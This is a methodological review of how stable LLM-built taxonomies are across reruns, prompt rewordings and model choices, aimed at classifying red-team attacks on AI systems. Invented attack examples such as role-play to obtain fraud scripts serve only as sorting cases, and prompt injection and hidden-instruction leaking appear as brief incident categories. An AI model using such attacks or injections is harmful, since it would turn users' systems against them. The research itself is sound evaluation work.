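A model's output often varies between runs even at temperature 0, where it always takes the most likely word. *LLM Stability* (Atil, Chittams and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on multiple-choice questions from eight tasks, running each question five times at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. In the median task, GPT-4o produced identical text all five times for only 3% of the questions, but it chose the same answer for 90%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, repeated its text exactly for 97%. Longer outputs varied more. These models are now old, but the difference between text and answers matters for taxonomies. Sorting attacks into fixed categories is like answering a multiple-choice question, while inventing names and definitions is free writing, where small variations can grow more.

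The variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a result. In an example from Bertrand and colleagues, 0.1 + (0.2 − 0.1) gives 0.2, but (0.1 + 0.2) − 0.1 gives 0.20000000000000004. Language model servers process many users' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of additions. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by the company Thinking Machines Lab that identifies changing batch sizes as the main reason hosted models vary. Fixing the seed doesn't remove this variation, because the seed controls only the random draw of words, not the arithmetic behind their probabilities (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

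Output can still vary when requests are sent one at a time. Servers often save the calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt starts the same way, which changes how much of the text the model processes at once. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studies the resulting differences in output when each request runs alone.

Such tiny differences can change which word the model picks only when two candidates have similar probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that they have a negligible effect on probabilities near 0 or 1 but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. Many choices between near-synonyms for a harm, such as "fraud" and "scams", fall in that middle range.

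Engineers can force the arithmetic into a fixed order, but doing so slows the server. In one test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed a fixed order cut the whole batch's output by 56%. The paper suggests this may be why providers largely limit the method to debugging and verification. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, notes that some reasoning models don't accept temperature 0 at all.

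Each step of a pipeline passes its changes on to the next, so comparing two complete runs doesn't reveal which step caused a difference. An analyst can find out by storing each step's output and rerunning only one step. Running k-means with 20 seeds on stored embeddings shows how much variation comes from the starting centres, and naming the groups of one stored partition 20 times shows how much comes from the labelling model. The number of model calls may also matter. In five-run tests on software-engineering taxonomies, *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026) found a clustering-based method more stable and attributed this partly to its fewer calls.

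### Eight models and the same customer feedback

Bagal and colleagues ran the most detailed rerun experiment, using anonymized customer-support feedback in several languages. They gave each of eight models summaries of the same 100 records in a single call and asked three questions: the top five reasons customers give feedback, the top three pain points, and the top feature requests. The models had to return a list of themes with a count and a short summary for each. The researchers requested ten runs per question at each provider's default sampling settings. They used no clustering, so all the variation came from the model calls.

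| Model | Valid answers (of 30) | Theme churn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 29 | 0.616 |
| GLM 5.2 | 27 | 0.657 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25 | 0.669 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30 | 0.706 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 28 | 0.715 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 14 | 0.817 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 29 | 0.854 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 30 | 0.877 |

Two five-theme lists with a churn of 0.6 share two themes. On average, therefore, even the most stable model replaced more than half of its list between runs, and the least stable replaced nearly all of it. The themes that recurred mostly kept their order, but too few recurred for this to mean much.

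Small differences between the models in this table are not meaningful. When Bagal and colleagues later repeated the test of Claude Fable 5 on the same 100 records, sending one call at a time, its churn was 0.552, a change of 0.06. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.7 Code is only 0.01.

The repeat was part of a test of corpus size, in which churn rose to 0.623 with 1,000 records and 0.726 with 5,000. The trend is plausible, since a larger collection can be divided in more ways, but the evidence is weak. The 95% intervals for 100 and 1,000 records overlap (0.487 to 0.616 and 0.534 to 0.712). With 5,000 records, only nine of 15 answers were valid, and the interval runs from 0.197 to 1. The trend also depends on the matching threshold. At 0.90, the strictest, churn is about 0.81 with both 100 and 1,000 records.

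When a theme recurred, its count differed by 8 to 10% on average across the three corpus sizes. This figure excludes pairs of runs with no theme in common, since they have no counts to compare. There were 12 such pairs out of 135 with 100 records, and 24 out of 135 with 1,000.

In another experiment, the researchers used only Claude Opus 4.8 and 1,000 records. They tried a minimal prompt, one with instructions to work upwards from individual records, and one with instructions to use standard names, stable boundaries and fixed tie-breaking rules. The third prompt had the lowest churn and was the only one to yield enough valid answers in every condition. Even with this prompt, churn was 0.765 when the model read all the records in one call.

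Splitting the records across several calls didn't reduce churn overall. When ten calls each analyzed 100 records and an eleventh combined their results, overall churn was 0.841. Compared with a single call, churn fell from 0.756 to 0.689 for the reasons customers gave feedback, but rose from 0.719 to 0.904 for pain points and from 0.820 to 0.931 for feature requests. This matters for red-team taxonomies because many pipelines process a collection in portions.

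Churn fell to 0.104 when the same model looked up themes and subthemes that a production system had already assigned to every record, instead of forming its own. Any theme that appeared in two runs had the same count in both. The system's advantage held at every matching threshold and corpus size, although those checks compared it with Claude Fable 5 and ran it on a different model.

The stored categories were the same in every run because nobody rebuilt them, so they don't show that a model can find the same themes twice. Bagal and colleagues acknowledge that rebuilding them could bring the instability back. For a harm taxonomy, 0.765 is the more relevant figure if the question is whether a fresh analysis would find the same harms. The lower figure applies to repeated reports that all use one existing taxonomy.

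### Two studies with steadier categories

Other researchers have found much more consistency. In *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.3 70B to describe how two reasoning models approach problems differently. Llama compared their written reasoning on the same questions and proposed distinguishing features, such as repeatedly checking the format of an answer. Their program then tested whether these features could identify which model had written a new piece of reasoning. When the features failed, Llama proposed more.

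The researchers ran this process on reasoning about Python code five times, each with a different seed. The runs produced 93 features. Automatic clustering by name and definition grouped them into 17 clusters. Of these, 11 had features from at least four runs, 3 had features from three runs, 2 had features from two runs, and 1 had features from a single run. If each cluster counts as one theme, theme churn would be roughly 0.12 to 0.34, depending on how many of the 11 most common clusters appeared in all five runs.

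That range is far below the churn for customer feedback, but the clusters are broader than the features. Even if all 11 common clusters appeared in every run, one feature per cluster in each run would account for only 69 of the 93 features. The other 24 or more must share a cluster with another feature from the same run, unless the clustering left some of them out. Two runs could therefore divide a theme into different features and still count as agreeing.

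The process also had a test to guide it, since a feature stayed useful only if it helped tell the two models apart. Early on, many features appeared in only one or two of the five runs, but after the sixth update, most had appeared in four. A pipeline that sorts red-team attacks usually has no comparable test to push separate runs towards the same categories, and it may stop before the runs converge.

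Jain, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics*, report still higher consistency for a single interview with a therapist who combines art therapy with ketamine treatment. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each analyzed the transcript six times at a temperature of 0.7, using a different seed each time. Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement), was 0.907 for Gemini, 0.853 for GPT-4o and 0.842 for Claude, all "almost perfect" on a common scale.

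The list of recurring themes looks less stable. For Gemini, no theme appeared in all six runs. Two appeared in five runs, one in four and three in only three. Counting only the listed themes, churn would be about 0.39 for Gemini, 0.36 for GPT-4o and 0.22 for Claude, so Gemini has the worst churn despite having the best kappa. The real values are probably higher, because the list leaves out every theme found in fewer than half the runs.

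The kappa of 0.907 reported for Gemini can't describe agreement on these themes. Six runs form 15 pairs. If a theme appears in five runs, ten pairs have it in both runs and five have it in only one, so two runs agree about it two-thirds of the time. That is the highest agreement possible for any theme that appears in some runs but not all. Kappa never exceeds the observed agreement, so it couldn't be above 0.67 here. The reported figure may instead measure agreement on the headings that the prompt prescribed (core themes, the therapist's methods, clients' experiences and the future outlook). The prompts also weren't quite identical, because each included the seed number as a label for the run.

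### Why the results differ so much

Part of the gap between these studies and the customer-feedback experiment comes from the material. A single interview covers a few connected subjects, and a model can read all of it at once. The reasoning came from two models working on one kind of task. Customer feedback is more varied, and a large red-team collection is closer to customer feedback than to an interview in this respect.

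Granularity, meaning how many categories a run returns and how narrow they are, also matters. Bagal and colleagues asked for short lists of top themes, which raises churn. Suppose a model finds the same ten equally common themes in every run but lists only five, chosen at random. Two lists would share 2.5 themes on average, giving a churn of 0.5. With lists of three, churn would be 0.7. A taxonomy that lists every harm doesn't have this problem, so its churn could be well below the figures for customer feedback. Even in complete lists, the number of categories can matter. With LDA, an older method that infers topics from words that occur together, *The Differential Meaning of Models* (2025) found that the seed mattered most with 5 topics and least with 200.

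The matching threshold alone could explain the difference from the interview study. At the loosest setting, 0.76, Claude Fable 5's churn on 100 feedback records falls within the 0.22 to 0.39 range calculated from the interview themes. Jain and colleagues used a threshold of 0.70, though with a different embedding model.

These explanations overlap, and no study has varied them one at a time. In the customer-feedback experiment, changing the corpus size changed churn by less than 0.2, while changing the matching threshold changed it by more than 0.4 for the same 100 records. When two studies disagree about stability, a difference in how they measured it is therefore the first explanation to consider. But measurement doesn't explain all of the churn, because even at the loosest threshold, more than a third of the feedback themes had no counterpart in the other run.

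### Steady counts and shifting contents

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) show in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* that repeated runs of an engineering hazard analysis can produce nearly the same number of findings while the contents of those findings change. They built a tool that uses language models for an established form of safety analysis. The tool checks how each command from one part of a system to another could cause harm by being absent, being wrong, coming at the wrong time, stopping too soon or lasting too long. Each harmful case is called an "unsafe control action".

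The researchers had the tool analyze its own design, using GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini under a list of written safety rules. They repeated the analysis with three seeds at temperature 0. With the full set of rules, the runs found 97 unsafe control actions on average, with a standard deviation of 2.3, or 2.4% of the mean. They also checked which of 29 safety principles surfaced in each analysis. Agreement between runs was only 0.54 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two runs. Given how often principles surfaced overall, two runs typically disagreed about six or seven of the 29.

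Without rules, the number of unsafe control actions varied much more (18%), but the kappa for principles was higher, at 0.75. The condition with the steadiest count therefore had less consistent contents, so an analyst who checked only the number of findings would have misjudged which condition was more stable.

The tool's design explains much of the steady count. The model lists the commands, the program creates exactly four slots for each one, and the model fills them in. The count can change only if the model lists more or fewer commands. The reported average and spread would fit runs with 96, 96 and 100 actions, where the last run has one more command than the others.

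The disagreement about principles may be partly due to wording. The tests counted a principle only if a fixed keyword search found it, so they would miss a run that expressed the same idea in unusual words. But the tests probably also understate the variation in ordinary use, because at temperature 0 a model doesn't pick words at random, which leaves nothing for the seed to change. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 128 unsafe control actions under each of the three seeds. Claude Sonnet 4, whose provider ignores the seed, averaged 253 with a standard deviation of 17.

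Tetteh and colleagues also describe a result that disappeared when they repeated it. In an early exploratory run at less strict settings, stronger rules brought out more of the eight principles that concern the tool's own governance, and only the strongest set brought out all eight. In the repeat at temperature 0, six surfaced with no rules and three with the full set. After two more repeats, they concluded that most of the apparent differences between rule sets were noise. Someone who stopped after the first run could have reported a pattern that wasn't there. Similarly, a researcher who compares red-team attacks on two models and runs the categorization only once for each could wrongly attribute a new harm category to the newer model.

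### What a fixed seed guarantees

Researchers often fix the seed, run their program once and describe the result as reproducible. Fixing the seed lets others check the calculation, but it only ensures that the program makes the same random choices each time. In the example with four attacks, a program whose seed starts the centres at (0,0) and (0,1) will sort the attacks by technique on every run, even though it would sort them by harm with another seed.

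*ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about AI in education, used LDA with 18 topics and the seed 42 for its main analysis. The researchers then repeated the analysis with five other seeds. Overall quality scores barely changed, and 18 topics still scored better than 15 or 20. But when they paired topics from different runs, the most typical words in each pair had an average Jaccard index of only about 0.34. If each topic had ten such words, a matched pair would share about five. The researchers therefore tell readers to treat their themes as reflecting "the seed=42 partition specifically".

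Even with a fixed seed, a harmless change to the data may change the result. The seed typically selects positions in a list, such as the first and third items, rather than particular attacks, so sorting the file by date or removing a duplicate can make different attacks the starting centres. The same seed can also produce different random numbers in another software library.

Categories can be stable even when results aren't exactly repeatable. Bertrand and colleagues ran a popular k-means program 30 times on each of eight datasets with the same seed. With more than two processor threads, the results differed between runs by around 0.00000000000001, but the items stayed in the same groups. The two programs that got stuck at a local optimum on the artificial data, by contrast, were perfectly repeatable.

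## What changes when the prompt is reworded

An analyst who fixes the seed still has to choose the prompt's wording. A paraphrase asks the same question in other words, so it should not change the categories, and any change it causes counts as instability. The categories should change if the reworded prompt asks a new question.

Suppose an attacker uses role-play to obtain a script for defrauding elderly bank customers. By subject, the attack is fraud. By technique it is role-play, and by victim it is harm to older people. Here it is with three other invented attacks:

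| Attack | Subject | Technique | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play to obtain a script for defrauding elderly bank customers | Fraud | Role-play | Older people |
| Plain request for fake job offers aimed at teenagers | Fraud | Plain request | Young people |
| Role-play to obtain bullying messages for a classmate | Harassment | Role-play | Young people |
| Plain request for threats to send to care-home residents | Harassment | Plain request | Older people |

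No two attacks share a category in more than one column, so the adjusted Rand index between any two of these taxonomies is −0.5, as low as in the k-means example with four attacks. Yet all three taxonomies sort every attack correctly. A low score between two runs is evidence of instability only if the model was asked the same question in both.

It can be hard to tell whether a reworded prompt still asks the same question. "What does the user want?" and "What is the user trying to achieve?" look like paraphrases, but the first might produce "a phone script" and the second "to steal from elderly bank customers". In *Answer is All You Need*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a test based on the difference between rewording an instruction and changing what it asks for. For each of several clustering tasks, GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of the correct instruction, ten versions that only implied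 it, and ten instructions that asked for something else. A method that follows instructions should do well with the paraphrases and worse with the wrong instructions.

The same design would work for grouping red-team attacks. Ten paraphrases of "group these by harm" should give nearly the same categories, and "group these by technique" should give different ones. The technique prompt is needed because a pipeline whose output didn't depend on the prompt would also look perfectly stable under paraphrase.

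### Where each prompt acts

In a pipeline like Clio's, the question that the summaries answer has the most influence, because it determines which texts lie close together. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with the sentences "I love cats" and "I love dogs". If a model is asked whether the writer loves animals, it answers yes for both, and the two answers get similar embeddings. If it is asked which animals the writer loves, its answers differ, and their embeddings are farther apart.

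Giving the question to the embedding model instead usually doesn't work. In *Lend Me Your Eyes*, Luo and Chatziafratis (2026) tested whether embeddings of customer messages would group by emotion when the question was about emotion, and by need when it was about need. Models trained without instructions followed the question about half the time, no better than a model that ignores it. Clio's embedding model, all-mpnet-base-v2, was also trained without instructions.

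The missing aspect is often present in the embedding but has too little weight to shape the groups. In Luo and Chatziafratis's tests on news articles, a simple classifier could identify the country of the event from ordinary embeddings with 94 to 96% accuracy, although the embeddings did not cluster well by country. The researchers then had a language model read each article together with the question, and gave more weight to the words it attended to. Clustering by country improved by 15 to 27 points on a 100-point scale, while the classifier's accuracy barely changed. For most of the embedding models tested, the gain was two to six times larger when the article named the country than when it only implied it. Attacks that never mention the victim's age may likewise be hard to group by victim, whatever the prompt. Clio's summaries are cruder than this reweighting because they drop words altogether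 instead of giving them less weight.

The naming prompt is used after the base groups are formed, so it can't move an attack from one base group to another. In Clio it can still change the upper levels, because Clio forms those from the groups' names and descriptions. If the prompt asks for names that mention victims, the bank-fraud group may be placed beside abuse in care homes instead of beside credit-card theft. The merging prompt then determines how broad the top categories are.

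When a model assigns texts to finished categories, its prompt includes the generated definitions. Löwe and Silcock's system generated a taxonomy from requests to a voice assistant. The definition of the smart-home category happened to include "speaker or playback volume", and that category received most of the requests labelled as audio in the reference data. One phrase in a definition of "fraud" could move attacks to a different category in the same way.

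Some pipelines also use a prompt before any of these steps, as Rowe and colleagues did to filter Reddit posts for AI harms.

### Instructions that set the number of categories

Instructions about the number, level or style of categories fix the granularity before the model has read any data. For example, a model is likely to produce a shorter list when asked to "list the main types of harm" than when asked to "name the specific harm in each attack".

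Without example categories to guide them, methods differ widely in how many categories they find. Löwe and Silcock ran two earlier methods without these optional examples on 3,080 banking queries that people had sorted into 77 categories. TopicGPT found 5 categories, and a method by Huang and He, which labels texts in batches and then merges the labels, found 131.

Löwe and Silcock also compared methods on 2,974 voice-assistant requests that have two sets of reference labels, 60 specific intents and 18 broad domains. They ran the earlier methods once for each set, with the same texts and the same prompt both times. TopicGPT formed 15 categories in one run and 12 in the other, while Huang and He's method formed 172 and 476. Löwe and Silcock use the comparison to show that a fixed prompt can't serve two purposes, but the gap between 172 and 476 also suggests severe instability, since nothing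 that should matter differed between the runs.

Their own system formed 57 categories for the intent task and 16 for the domain task, close to the reference numbers, when the prompt stated a purpose (such as "cluster by issue type") but set no range for the number of categories. Changing the purpose changes the question, so a different set of categories is a legitimate response.

Removing the statement of purpose had a less clear effect. The adjusted Rand index against the reference labels fell by 0.05 on average over seven datasets, but the whole drop came from CLINC150, a set of requests to digital assistants, where the index fell from 0.81 to 0.39. On the other six datasets it rose by about 0.01 on average. These were single runs, and the system's score varied most between seeds on CLINC150, with a standard deviation of 0.23. The system also still had a permitted range, which would have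 conveyed much of the intended level.

The range itself, set to within 20% of the true number of categories, raised the index by 0.10 on average. Its effect was clearest on a dataset of 4,156 question titles from 121 online forums. The system formed 117 categories with the range and 35 without it, and the index was 0.46 with the range and 0.18 without. That difference in the index is far larger than the variation between seeds on the same dataset.

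If the prompt for a harm taxonomy asks for 10 to 15 categories, it limits the number the model can return, so getting 12 in every run isn't evidence that the attacks contain 12 kinds of harm.

### Prompt stability scoring

The best-developed test of rewording dates from 2024 and comes from the social sciences, where researchers use language models to label texts. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2025), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, adapted the way researchers check whether human coders agree. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

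alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) ÷ (disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose a model sorts attacks into "harmful" and "harmless" under two prompts, and the labels differ for 10% of attacks. If half the attacks are harmful, chance disagreement is 50% and alpha is 0.8. If only a tenth are harmful, chance disagreement is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% and alpha is 0.44. The same number of changed labels lowers alpha more when one class is rare.

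To measure stability within a prompt, Barrie and colleagues had GPT-3.5 label up to 500 texts 30 times with the same wording. To measure stability between prompts, they used the paraphrasing program PEGASUS to write ten versions of the prompt at each of 25 temperatures, from 0.1 to 5, and had the model label the texts three times with each version. Higher temperatures gave looser paraphrases, some of them garbled. The line that specified the answer format stayed the same.

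They applied this to twelve labelling tasks on six datasets, including senators' tweets, party manifestos and news articles. When the same prompt was repeated, most tasks scored above 0.8. When the prompt was reworded, agreement generally fell as the paraphrases became looser, which is expected once they stop making sense as instructions. More worryingly, agreement on some tasks fell quickly even at low temperatures. One of these tasks was guessing how people voted from profiles that left out their party and ideology. A newer OpenAI model was more stable overall on the worst tasks, but about as unstable as before on guessing votes.

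Barrie and colleagues advise researchers to investigate any score below 0.8 and to check whether the paraphrase that caused it still means the same thing as the original prompt. They don't set a minimum acceptable score.

Later work found large effects from paraphrases written by hand. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, wrote 20 equivalent prompts for sorting 500 questions into six types by the answer they call for. At temperature 0, GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 55% to 81% depending on the prompt. In fact-checking, where the model rated statements on a six-step scale of truthfulness, pairs of prompts agreed exactly on just 46 to 71% of statements. Liu reports that fact-checking was much steadier than question sorting, and suggests that a model's factual knowledge makes it less sensitive to wording, but that result depends on giving partial credit for near misses.

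The effect also depends on the kind of rewording. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), restructuring the clauses of a prompt shifted the labels by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings. Replacing words with synonyms shifted them by only 3 points, which was not statistically significant. A stability test that only swaps synonyms could therefore miss most of the instability in the labels.

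All three studies have models assign texts to given classes rather than create the classes themselves. Their prompts tell the model which answers are allowed, so a paraphrase can move a text from one class to another but can't add, split or remove a class. A high prompt stability score for sorting attacks into "fraud" and "harassment" doesn't show whether a model creating its own categories would still produce those two if the prompt were reworded.

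### When the model invents the categories

*When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing categories that models invent, though it uses public comments instead of red-team attacks. The 1,260 comments responded to a proposed US rule about which foods shops must stock if they accept food benefits. Four models stated whether each comment supported the rule and named its main argument in one or two words of their own. The researchers wrote five versions of the prompt: a minimal one, one with headings and bullet points, one with near-synonyms, one that cast the model as a senior policy analyst, and one with explanations and examples.

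Across the five versions of the prompt, GPT-5.4's accuracy on the fixed classes, support and opposition, stayed between 92% and 93%, while the number of distinct arguments it generated in the same answers ranged from 196 to 288. The same rewording could also have opposite effects on different models. The version with explanations and examples gave GPT-5.4, Llama and Mistral their shortest lists of arguments and Gemini its longest.

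The labels overlapped little. Between two versions of the prompt on the same model, the label lists had an average Jaccard index of 0.13, which means two lists of 200 labels would share about 46. This overstates the disagreement, because "Food Access" and "Reduced Food Access" counted as different labels. But some labels also differed in meaning. Gemini labeled one comment "Retailer Burden" under two versions of the prompt, and "Small Businesses", "Food Access Concerns" and "Food Deserts" under the other three. Some of these labels concern shopkeepers and others shoppers, much as the bank attack can be about fraud or about older people.

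Najera and colleagues ran each version of the prompt only once per model, so their results don't separate the effect of wording from chance. Chance could explain much of the difference, since most themes in the customer-feedback experiment changed between runs of an identical prompt. An analyst could separate the two by running each paraphrase several times and comparing theme churn between runs of the same prompt with churn between runs of different prompts. If these figures were 0.60 and 0.62, the wording would have added almost nothing, whereas 0.20 and 0.60 would indicate that wording was the main cause.

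The prompts also weren't all strict paraphrases. The longest one included "Cost" and "Nutrition" as examples, which could have steered the model towards those labels. A red-team prompt that includes "fraud" as an example harm category carries the same risk.

### Would a good prompt solve the problem?

A prompt that says "group by harm, not by technique, into 10 to 15 categories" removes two large sources of variation, the basis for grouping and the number of categories. This partly supports the objection that these experiments compare careless prompts with careful ones, and that a sufficiently good prompt would give stable categories.

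Careful wording has not removed the remaining variation. Bagal and colleagues tried three prompts on customer feedback, and even the best left churn at about 0.8. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues studied labelling with fixed classes. They repeated 37 tasks from published social science with 18 models and checked how often the labels led to a wrong statistical conclusion. Even with the best models, this happened for about 31% of hypotheses. Prompt engineering choices accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in this risk.

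No style of prompt was reliably safer, but individual prompts gave different answers. By choosing among the tested models and a handful of paraphrases, a researcher could have produced a false positive for 94% of the hypotheses where no effect existed.

Researchers who refine a prompt also have to choose when to stop. In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025), a study of interview analysis in software engineering, the researchers wrote eight versions of the prompt for the first coding step before they used its output. Revision can fix real faults, but another team might stop at a different version for equally good reasons. If researchers stop when the categories look right, the final taxonomy partly reflects what they expected to find.

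A majority vote over several prompts avoids relying on any one of them. In Liu's question-sorting task, voting over ten prompts raised agreement from 0.71 to about 0.95 for GPT-4o mini, though Liu warns that a vote can entrench a shared error. Voting is straightforward only when every prompt uses the same classes. If one run has "elder fraud" and another has "impersonation scams", someone must first decide whether they are the same category.

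The stronger reply to the objection is that even careful writing leaves several equally reasonable prompts. The instruction "Group by harm" doesn't specify whether the harm in the bank attack is the theft or the exploitation of older people. The analyst can add a rule for that case, then another for fake job offers aimed at teenagers, and so on. Najera and colleagues tested the end point of this process by giving the models a list of 17 categories written by experts. The number of themes fell to 15 or 16, but the themes the four models usually chose still differed for 61% of the comments. A prompt that detailed stabilizes the list of categories, but only because people have already written the list.

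## What changes when another model does the labelling

Replacing the labelling model can change a taxonomy in several ways, because these pipelines use language models for three tasks: naming groups that have already been formed, assigning texts to existing categories, and inventing the categories.

The role-play attack asks for a script to defraud elderly bank customers. One model might name the attack's group "elder fraud" and another "bank impersonation". If both choose from a fixed list of categories, one might assign the attack to "fraud" and the other to "manipulation of vulnerable people". If they invent their own lists, only one might create a category for harm to older people.

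Most published comparisons of models test assignment, which is the easiest task to score because all the models choose from the same options. None of the comparisons below used red-team attacks, though one used reports of AI security and harm incidents.

### Naming groups that already exist

Sharabiani, Mahani and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI exceeds clinical experts in predicting acute kidney injury*, came close to a test of naming, using medical records. They converted the written diagnoses and procedures for 963 heart operations on children into embeddings and sorted them into ten groups with a variant of k-means. They repeated the clustering ten times, with 100 random starts each time, and the ten partitions had an average adjusted Rand index of 0.83. An OpenAI model then named the groups from five of the runs, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro named those from the other five. (The article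 mentions GPT-4o in one place and GPT-4 Turbo in another.)

The researchers call the names "quite consistent" but give no score. They print four of the ten sets, two from each company's model, matching groups by the patients they share. In seven of the ten groups, all four names refer to the same condition or operation, such as a heart transplant. The names for the other three vary more. For one of these, both OpenAI names mention a conduit, a tube that surgeons implant to carry blood from the heart, while both Gemini names mention valve replacement.

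This looks like a difference between the models, but each set of names also comes from a different clustering run. If four names split into two pairs, the pairs will match the companies one time in three by chance. A cleaner test would have both models name all ten partitions, several times each.

Matching categories by their printed names can also mislead. In one run, the OpenAI model used "Complex Congenital Heart Disease" for a group that Gemini associated with single-ventricle hearts. Gemini used almost the same phrase, "Complex Congenital Heart Defects", for another group. Matching by name would pair these two groups, although they probably contain mostly different patients.

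Names for red-team attacks would probably vary more than names for the hospital records, which consist of standard medical terms that a model can copy. Each model also read all the records at once, whereas Clio's labelling model sees only a sample from each group.

A category can have more than one good name. *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (2025) reports that a language model's names for groups of scientific papers can closely resemble those of human experts, but several different names for the same group could be that close.

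A developer's harm policy may shape how its model labels harmful material. A model trained on one company's rules may call an attack "abuse" where another company's model calls it a legitimate question. Refusals can also leave gaps. CiteSpace (2025), which makes software for mapping research literature, left GPT-5 out of a comparison because the model, for safety reasons, stopped summarizing a collection on terrorism.

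### Assigning texts to a fixed list

Models agree fairly well when they sort ordinary texts into a short list of categories. De Melo (2026), in *Cross-Provider Consistency of LLM-Based Semantic Enrichment for e-Science Workflows*, had five models assign 2,387 hit songs to ten themes. Any two models gave the same theme to 76 to 84% of the songs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 to 0.81. Love was the most common theme for all five models, but the second most common was sex for ChatGPT and Gemini and heartbreak for Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral. A ranking of harms by frequency could depend on the model in the same way. Each model labelled each song only once, so some of the disagreement may be due to chance.

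The labelling models had more freedom in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026), which studies what 16 models write when the prompt contains no topic. GPT-OSS-120B, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each labelled 32,768 of these texts, naming a broad category for each text in its own words. The labelling prompt listed example categories, such as mathematics and biology, so the task falls between assigning texts to given categories and inventing new ones.

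Each pair of models agreed on 72 to 75% of the texts, and all three agreed on 63%. So exactly two agreed on about 28%, and all three gave different answers for about 8%.

Kwon and Zou merged variants such as "sport" and "sports" by hand, which raised agreement by about three points. The main remaining disagreements were between medicine and biology and between computer science and mathematics. A text with Python code for a mathematical problem, for example, fits both computer science and mathematics. These disagreements hardly affected the main result, because all three labelling models labelled more than half of GPT-OSS's texts as mathematics or programming. But this doesn't show that the models distinguish the two categories consistently, since moving texts between them leaves their combined share unchanged.

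Incident reports are closer to red-team data. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, compared a list of risks from OWASP, a community of software security specialists, with 6,639 recorded incidents. Of these, 6,297 came from databases of software vulnerabilities and 342 from a collection of reports of harm caused by AI. Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3 each assigned every incident to one of 20 categories or to "out of scope", and their answers counted as votes. Lambros and Wilson treated a label as more certain if all three models chose it, less certain if two did, and ambiguous if all three differed.

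People then checked samples of the labels. About 93% of the incidents filed under "prompt injection" (commands that override a model's instructions) belonged there. Only 13% of those filed under "vector and embedding weaknesses" (attacks on a system's stored embeddings) belonged in that category. The models confused it with the poisoning of data and models. They also did not reliably separate "hidden context exposure" (the leaking of a system's hidden instructions) from prompt injection. Many incidents involve both, because attackers obtain the instructions so they can write a better injection.

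Three other categories overlap even more: "misinformation", "weaponized LLM abuse" and "cross-modal safety bypass" (attacks through images, video or audio). A deepfake video that spreads political disinformation fits all three. Human reviewers also found these cases hard to resolve, so a more capable labelling model might choose more consistently without being more correct.

The precision checks covered only the software vulnerabilities, so the accuracy of the votes on the 342 harm reports is unknown. Lambros and Wilson also classified 46 incidents that another OWASP group had curated and reproduced only 26% of that group's labels.

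To test whether a different model would change the results, four single models relabelled incidents that a person had already checked. Their balanced accuracy, which gives rare and common categories equal weight, was 0.69 to 0.74, compared with 0.86 for the classifier behind the original ranking. The order of the categories by frequency changed much less. The original order had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the order based on human labels, and no replacement did measurably better. The test is narrow because three of the four replacements had taken part in the original vote.

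The classifiers differed in their use of the "out of scope" label. About 38% of the human-checked incidents were out of scope. The original classifier never applied the label, while one of the other models correctly applied it to about half of those incidents. A labelling model that never uses this label would put every text in a harm category, including texts that fit none of them.

### Inventing the categories

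*How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* directly tests models' ability to invent categories. The researchers collected eight taxonomies that software engineering experts had built by hand, along with the source material for each, which ranged from 81 to 1,946 items such as bug reports and pieces of code. Five models then built new taxonomies from the same material, each using two methods. TnT-LLM works through the material in batches, and CLIMB groups it with k-means before a model names and merges the groups.

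In each cell of this table, the first number is for TnT-LLM and the second for CLIMB:

| Model | Coverage of human categories | Size relative to human taxonomy | Annotator agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.90 / 0.85 | 1.91 / 0.98 | 0.60 / 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.88 / 0.82 | 0.97 / 0.99 | 0.65 / 0.49 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.89 / 0.81 | 1.37 / 0.89 | 0.57 / 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.87 / 0.78 | 1.04 / 0.86 | 0.62 / 0.59 |
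| Mistral Large 3 | 0.88 / 0.77 | 1.24 / 0.96 | 0.58 / 0.52 |

Coverage runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the generated headings capture the human ones, allowing for small differences in wording. It doesn't penalize extra categories. The researchers conclude that the choice of model has little effect on how well the taxonomies match, which is true of coverage under TnT-LLM but not of size. Although the prompts specified how many categories to produce, GPT-5.2's taxonomies under TnT-LLM were on average almost twice as large as the human ones, while Gemini's were about the right size.

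Coverage also compares each generated taxonomy with the human one, not with the other generated ones. Two taxonomies that each contain 88% of the human categories might share only 76% of them, and their extra categories could be completely different. Comparing the five models' taxonomies directly would be a better test of stability.

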